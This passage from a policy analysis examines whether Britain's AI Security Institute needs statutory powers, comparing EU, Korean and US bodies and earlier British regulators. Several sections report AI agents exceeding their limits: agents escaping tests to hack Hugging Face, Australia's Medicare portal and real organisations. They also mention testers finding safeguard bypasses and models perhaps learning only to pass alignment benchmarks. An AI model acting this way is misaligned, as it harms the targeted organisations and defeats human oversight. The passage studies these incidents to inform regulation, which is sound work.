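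The institute tests models, publishes research and gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. In May 2026 it published results showing that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The institute also briefs ministers. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this highly uncertain.

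Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs in September that the institute was among the organisations whose AI agents had taken serious actions that nobody intended. The institute had deliberately given its agent internet access. It stopped the work concerned, investigated and published the results, and now monitors its tests in real time.

### Access by agreement

At Bletchley Park, the leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The institute's staff tell the developer what their tests find, and the developer decides what to change and when to release the model.

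Within six months of the agreement, in spring 2024, Politico reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The Commons science committee took up the complaint, according to Computer Weekly, and asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models (WiredGov). In 1965 Kenneth Robinson had threatened to name drug companies in the same way, but he did not do it.

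In other cases the institute received a model late, or tested it but could not act on what it found. Google DeepMind told TIME magazine in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model that March. In a June 2026 debate, which Westminster Brief published as *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that Anthropic had released Mythos and Fable 5 even though the institute had found ways round their safeguards. Some of these methods could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

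That complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the institute reported in 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If one flaw were enough to block a release, no company could release a system. The peer did not say which flaws Anthropic had fixed before release, but nobody in government could have required the company to fix them.

A foreign government can also interrupt access. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, and had then reversed the request. The administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026),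 published on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, is consistent with the story. It said that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

The institute can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download and run them. But it may not get access until they are released to the public, after which they cannot be recalled. Chinese developers produce many of these models and have made no testing agreement with the institute comparable to those with the American companies.

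### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer words. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill in the next year would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body to make it independent of ministers.

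The bill did not appear, and in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. That July, an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Under this approach, the regulator for each field, such as medicines or finance, regulates the use of AI in that field, and no regulator oversees the model itself.

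In October Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer when asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute, which she described as committed to scientific research (Parallel Parliament). Neither minister rejected the idea, but they did not repeat Kyle's promise. In May 2026, when an MP said that voluntary commitments were not enough, the minister pointed to existing rules that applied at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (Westminster Brief).

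The weakness of this approach became clear in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents, so there was no point of use for a regulator to oversee. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

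Narayan had just become the minister responsible for the institute, after the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to the Cabinet Office that summer. Narayan attends Cabinet and also holds a post in the business department. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the old technology department.

In a letter to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Journalists read these statements as indecisive, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

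The closest thing to an AI security law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are considering whether this regime could also cover serious AI incidents and near misses. That would help hospitals and utilities defend themselves, but the reporting duty would not give the institute a right to access AI models.

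### A prime minister and a business secretary

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that people must remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
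- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it from people who would misuse it

He said the independent experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. For now, he asked companies to be open and offered the institute's help in evaluating their models.

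Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory outside testing before release. He argued that Britain relies on the most advanced American systems and should not make them harder to obtain, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). He also said that making the risks disappear was "not as easy" as passing a law, according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026).

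The two positions are compatible if Burnham wants independent checks only by international agreement and Reynolds objects only to Britain acting alone. In that case, British developers and the public will wait for the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to agree. The government has not said what it will do if they refuse.

### Arguments for a statute

Supporters of a statute want it to do three things, the first of which is to protect the institute's existence. A petition to Parliament in 2025 argued that legal authority would protect the institute's "impartiality and longevity", though few people signed it (Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025)). Ministers have already changed the institute's name, priorities and department without asking Parliament, and they dismantled the data ethics centre in the same way. The institute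 has more political support than the centre had. Burnham praised Sunak, a Conservative, for founding it, and called it a "global asset". Its position is therefore safe for now, but it depends on the prime minister's good opinion, which it could lose.

The main argument is about access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted a statutory right of access, even though it credited voluntary co-operation with making the institute's work possible. It also recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm that would apply whether or not the institute had tested a model. The peer who raised the Anthropic releases went further and asked for a power to delay or prevent a launch.

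A statute could also make the institute answer to Parliament. The same committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026 and was still trying to arrange a date in September. Its letter to Henry de Zoete (2026) said the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. An Act could require an annual report, oblige the director to give evidence, and name someone outside the institute to investigate an accident like the one that summer.

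### Arguments against a statute

Ministers have mostly argued that existing regulators should oversee AI. This works well for harms that depend on context, such as a faulty diagnosis or an unfair loan decision, because the regulator for that field knows what a good decision looks like. A model that can help someone build a weapon poses the same danger in every field, so the approach works badly there. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found gaps even in the regulation of ordinary harms. No single body co-ordinates the regulators, and developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

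Reynolds's argument about American models is harder to answer. Most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, so Parliament could enforce a right of access mainly by restricting sales in Britain. A company might then launch late in Britain or not at all. The Telegraph's report also shows that a British statute could not have guaranteed access, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. But the argument depends on companies being willing to give up the British market to avoid a test they already accept voluntarily. Those that now co-operate would lose little if the law required no more than the existing agreements do.

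Others worry that developers might share less with a body that could punish them. Developers now give the institute unreleased models, sometimes with weakened safeguards, and discuss flaws they have not yet fixed. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the government said it was not a regulator and would not determine regulation, partly to reassure the companies. Parliament faced the same problem with England's healthcare safety investigators, and gave them a right to demand documents but no power to punish. A similar law could give the institute access and leave enforcement to another body.

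Lloyd's answer hinted at a related argument, that a research body should stay out of enforcement. Scientists who also decide whether a product can be sold may soften their findings to avoid a dispute, or come under pressure from companies that stand to lose money. That is a good reason to separate testing from licensing, but a poor one for leaving the testers under a minister's control, since a minister can also press them to soften a result.

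In his October speech, Narayan argued that laws need expert institutions. He recalled that Parliament's early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four men to enforce them. This example works against his own government's caution, because the 1833 Act also gave the inspectors the right to enter the mills, while the institute's hundred experts must wait to be invited.

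### The EU AI Office

The European Union has given a government AI body the powers that British MPs want. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, followed that summer. The Act gives the Commission the powers over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency.

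The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must notify the Commission of these models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

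The Office can now take a case through several steps:

1. It can ask a developer for documents and information. Giving false or misleading answers can lead to a fine.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
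4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. It would have had to move very quickly to complete a case within the first four months, so the powers are too new to judge by their results.

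In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, on how to meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has the same duties under the Act as the firms that signed and must find another way to prove that it meets them, whereas a firm that refused the Bletchley agreement would have had no further obligation. The code resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, since the industry helped to shape the rules and a public authority enforces them.

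The UK institute often tests models before release with developers' consent, but the Act does not require a developer to wait for the Office to test a model before releasing it. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so officials may first examine a dangerous model when the public is already using it. The Office can require information and impose heavy sanctions, but it has no power to license general-purpose models.

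### South Korea's institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and co-operating with other countries.

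The law therefore gives the institute a legal basis but no power over companies. Its continued existence is not guaranteed either, because the Act allows the minister to operate an institute but does not require it.

The powers belong to the science ministry. Developers of the largest models, which a decree defines as those trained with at least 10^26 operations, must assess and reduce their risks and send the ministry the results. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect premises and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. A company owes the institute no duty to let it test a model, but a company that refused would still have to satisfy the ministry, which can ask the institute for advice.

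## What the earlier cases suggest for AI evaluation bodies

The UK institute and the US center are about three years old. Each of the four British bodies that became statutory regulators operated for at least five years before its Act, so neither AI body is late. The cases are more useful for asking whether the conditions that led to those Acts exist now.

### Routine work and support for a law

Both bodies regularly test models from a small group of named companies, a routine that the transplant authority and the data ethics centre lacked. But AI developers have agreed only to let testers examine their models, whereas British drug companies agreed in 1963 to wait for clearance. If legislators wrote only current practice into law, developers would have to submit to tests but could ignore the results.

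Some AI developers want legislation, but on their own terms. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company also argued for a stronger version of California's AI law SB 53 than the one that passed. Mowshowitz (2026), who reprinted Amodei's statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so many state laws. A similar dispute over local rules helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills.

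Much of the resistance to a law now comes from inside the two governments. When six companies signed the White House accord in September, Amodei called it only "a start", but David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought Sacks was treating the matter as finished. British ministers shelved the pesticides bill in 1972 for much the same reason, because a voluntary scheme seemed to be working. The accord does mention future "laws or regulations", but that threat is too vague to put pressure on anyone.

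Politicians are paying more attention. Chris Painter, president of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, testified before a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley at a hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But a hearing doesn't commit anyone to a vote, and Congress also held hearings on forensic science after 2009 without passing a law.

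### Incidents that companies find in their own records

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. The best documented is the breach of a data portal run for Australia's Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence, based on emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** An agent that OpenAI was using internally, without the safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
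- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the vulnerability existed.
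- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach, nine days after the email.

OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026).

Pre-release testing was not designed to catch this kind of harm, because the agent was working inside the company. A duty to report incidents would have helped a little. The draft Great American AI Act would give developers 15 days to report. If that period had started on 12 August and the breach had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. No reporting deadline would have helped during the first eight weeks, when the company apparently did not know what its agent had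 done. The Australian government also lost more than a week after the email arrived, so a reporting law needs to name an office responsible for reading reports.

Anthropic's incidents also came to light through its own records. In July it disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that were meant to be simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts and that a fourth case emerged in August while staff were gathering material to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

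British doctors used yellow cards to report side effects in their own patients, which gave the committee evidence that drug companies did not control. No comparable outsiders observe AI agents at work inside a developer. Services Australia began to investigate only after OpenAI wrote to it.

The number of incidents makes legislation more likely, but probably less than people in the field expect. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might do little until "some scary thing happens", and then rush to strengthen the center. Three of the four British conversions happened without a national disaster, and laws that follow an accident tend to cover only that kind of accident. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. After Medicare, the bill will very likely cover reporting, but it may cover testing in much less detail.

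### Hold-outs and rival agencies

The clearest hold-outs are the Chinese developers of open-weight models, who resemble the pesticide importers of the 1980s. But inspectors could enforce the British pesticides law against the importers' stock, whereas a law on AI could not easily stop people from copying a model that is already on the internet. American developers can therefore argue against a law on the grounds that it might bind them but not their foreign competitors.

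A developer can also co-operate badly without refusing, by handing a model over late or leaving the testers too little time. This is harder to expose than Ian Craft's open defiance of the IVF authority, because the agreements are mostly secret and outsiders do not know how much time the developer promised.

The UK institute has no rival in Britain as a tester of advanced models. It also has influence in Downing Street because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. That influence depends on one appointment, and a new prime minister could choose someone else.

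The US center has several competitors, including the National Security Agency and the companies' own auditors. In September Trump said he would also create a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Transformer reported that some members of Congress have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth may conflict with safety. The closest precedent may be the American recombinant DNA committee, which lost its say over gene therapy trials to the medicines regulator.

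### Where the comparison fails

The earlier British bodies oversaw many firms, clinics or laboratories, most of them in Britain. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, and nearly all are American. Voluntary agreements are easy to negotiate with so few companies, but a regulator may hesitate to punish a company it cannot replace, as peers feared would happen with Eurofins in forensic science. The companies can also outspend the government bodies. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's budget in 2025.

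AI also changes faster than legislatures usually act. The UK institute found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. If that rate continued, the length would double twelve times in five years, the shortest wait for an Act among the four conversions. Any law that fixed a test or a computing threshold would be out of date before officials could enforce it. NIH's 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering were hard to change for a similar reason.

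It is unclear what a regulator should test for. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the model to pass. AI evaluation bodies are more like the English police's digital units than like the fingerprint bureaux, which had established methods to copy.

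Secrecy is harder to avoid in AI evaluation than it was for pesticides. Publishing the details of a test for weapons knowledge could help someone who wants a weapon, and testers who find a way around a safeguard have good reason to keep the method private. So the public has to trust a summary written by testers who usually depend on the developer for their evidence.

### What METR could see

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much that dependence matters. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because other evidence about the model had since appeared.

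*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) dealt with a different risk, that a model might act against its makers' wishes where mistakes are costly. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version, which the public could not read, made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

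A conclusion that depends on models' limited capability becomes less reassuring with each new model. Anthropic had already raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". In the same report, the company disclosed that its filters against bioweapons misuse had been off for eleven months on about 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, but outsiders learned of it only when the company disclosed it.

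The terms improved in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access much like that of employees. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six staff would have this access and the company could not veto their reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had extensive access to private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

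Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not check most of its reasoning. The report discloses that Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information and cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to protect information that could help its competitors. METR had secured the right to state whether its findings depended on the removed material, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust. A statute could give government testers the same right.

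### Four legal designs

Legislators who wanted to strengthen AI evaluation could choose among four designs, and people have published proposals for each. Some bills combine them.

| Design | Recent proposal | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator becomes the regulator | SAFE AI Act | Authority for IVF and embryo research |
| A separate regulator relies on the evaluator's tests | Ada Lovelace Institute's call for a regulator, with the UK institute as its tester | Safety inspectors who used the genetic engineering group's advice |
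| The evaluator gains only a right of access | Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's recommendation | Healthcare safety investigators |
| Licensed private verifiers do the testing | Great American AI Act | Accreditation of forensic laboratories |

Turning the evaluator into the regulator would give power to the people who already have the expertise. When the Medicines Act took effect, staff who had advised Dunlop's committee went on to handle licences, so companies dealt with people who knew their products. The usual objection is that developers would stop discussing their models' weaknesses with people who could block a launch. Another is that the UK institute, had it been the regulator, would have had to investigate an accident in its own testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 model went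 beyond a simulated hacking task in nine of the institute's 43 attempts and affected real people and organisations.

With a separate regulator, scientists could report their findings and leave others to decide whether to stop a product. But the regulator might ignore those findings. The US government blocked Mythos and Fable with little regard for the center's results, and a new agency with its own lawyers and priorities could also disregard them. It would also need enough experts to understand the tests, and experts are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that a new PhD who joins an AI company often earns twice the pay cap for most federal workers. It proposes a laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor but that could pay closer to market rates. A small version would cost a few tens of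 millions of dollars a year. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up, so a government that wanted both a new regulator and a new laboratory would wait a long time for either.

A right of access would be the easiest of the four to legislate for. Britain's 1978 rules on genetic engineering, which also required little, stayed in force after experts became less alarmed. Developers that already let the UK institute test their models would lose almost nothing if the law required them to, and the law would also bind any that later changed their minds. The objection is that the institute could find a serious flaw and report it to the developer and ministers, but have no power to stop the company from releasing the model.

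Private verifiers can be paid at industry rates, can work with several competitors, and may already work inside the companies they assess. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside the companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Amodei has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks.

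Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with bank supervision. He is right on the main point, that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor but Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked. He added that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. A licensing law could solve part of this by preventing developers from dismissing verifiers who criticise them. Funding is a harder problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they assess, but concedes that nobody has settled how to fund them. Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses adopt AI. In English forensic science, accreditation by a fee-charging body did not prevent the suspected manipulation at Randox.

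### A developer that cuts testing to days

Suppose an American developer has agreed to give government testers three weeks with each new model. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer hands over its next model five days before release. By the fourth day the testers have found a way to extract instructions for making a dangerous substance, but have not begun to test how the model behaves as an agent. The developer blocks that one method and launches on schedule.

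Today the testers could keep testing after the launch and tell ministers what they had missed. Ministers could publicly name the company, but they could not make it delay the launch.

If the evaluator were a regulator that licensed models, the developer would gain nothing by handing a model over late, because it could not launch until the tests were finished. The testers would instead be under pressure to finish quickly. Dunlop's committee took almost three months on average to reach a marketing decision, and an AI company would call even three weeks ruinous if its competitors were free to launch. A British licence would also apply only in Britain, so the developer could release the model in the United States, where a criminal could use it to attack a British hospital.

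A separate regulator would receive a report that testers had found one flaw and had not looked for others. Its power to act would depend on who had the burden of proof. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval, so missing tests would count against it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and five days of testing would rarely produce enough evidence. A developer that allowed less time for testing would therefore be less likely to be ordered to stop. This is a serious weakness in the draft, and a minimum testing period would remove much of it.

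The wording of an Act would also decide the result if the UK institute had only a right of access. Unless the Act specified how long the testers could have, and with what computing power and documents, the developer in this example would comply fully by giving them five days. Even if the Act guaranteed three weeks, the institute could not delay the launch unless the Act also required that period to end first.

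A shortened test matters least under the fourth design, because an embedded verifier would probably have seen the model during training and heard about the new deadline as soon as managers set it. But the verifier might be tempted to call five days adequate if its next contract depended on the developer. Under the Great American AI Act, the verifier could advise the company to wait, and the company could decline. The government could act if the developer had published a safety framework promising three weeks of testing and the law made that promise binding, but such a law would give developers a reason to promise less.

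Only a power to approve models, or an order to stop, would prevent this launch. Trump's executive order rules out compulsory clearance, and Jonathan Reynolds has rejected compulsory testing before release in Britain. A right of access has a better chance of passing, and ministers could build on it, as they did between 1978 and 1989 with the British duty to notify genetic engineering. An access law for AI could include a clause letting them add a minimum testing period, and later a power to delay a launch, through regulations approved by Parliament. Without that clause, each addition would need a new bill.
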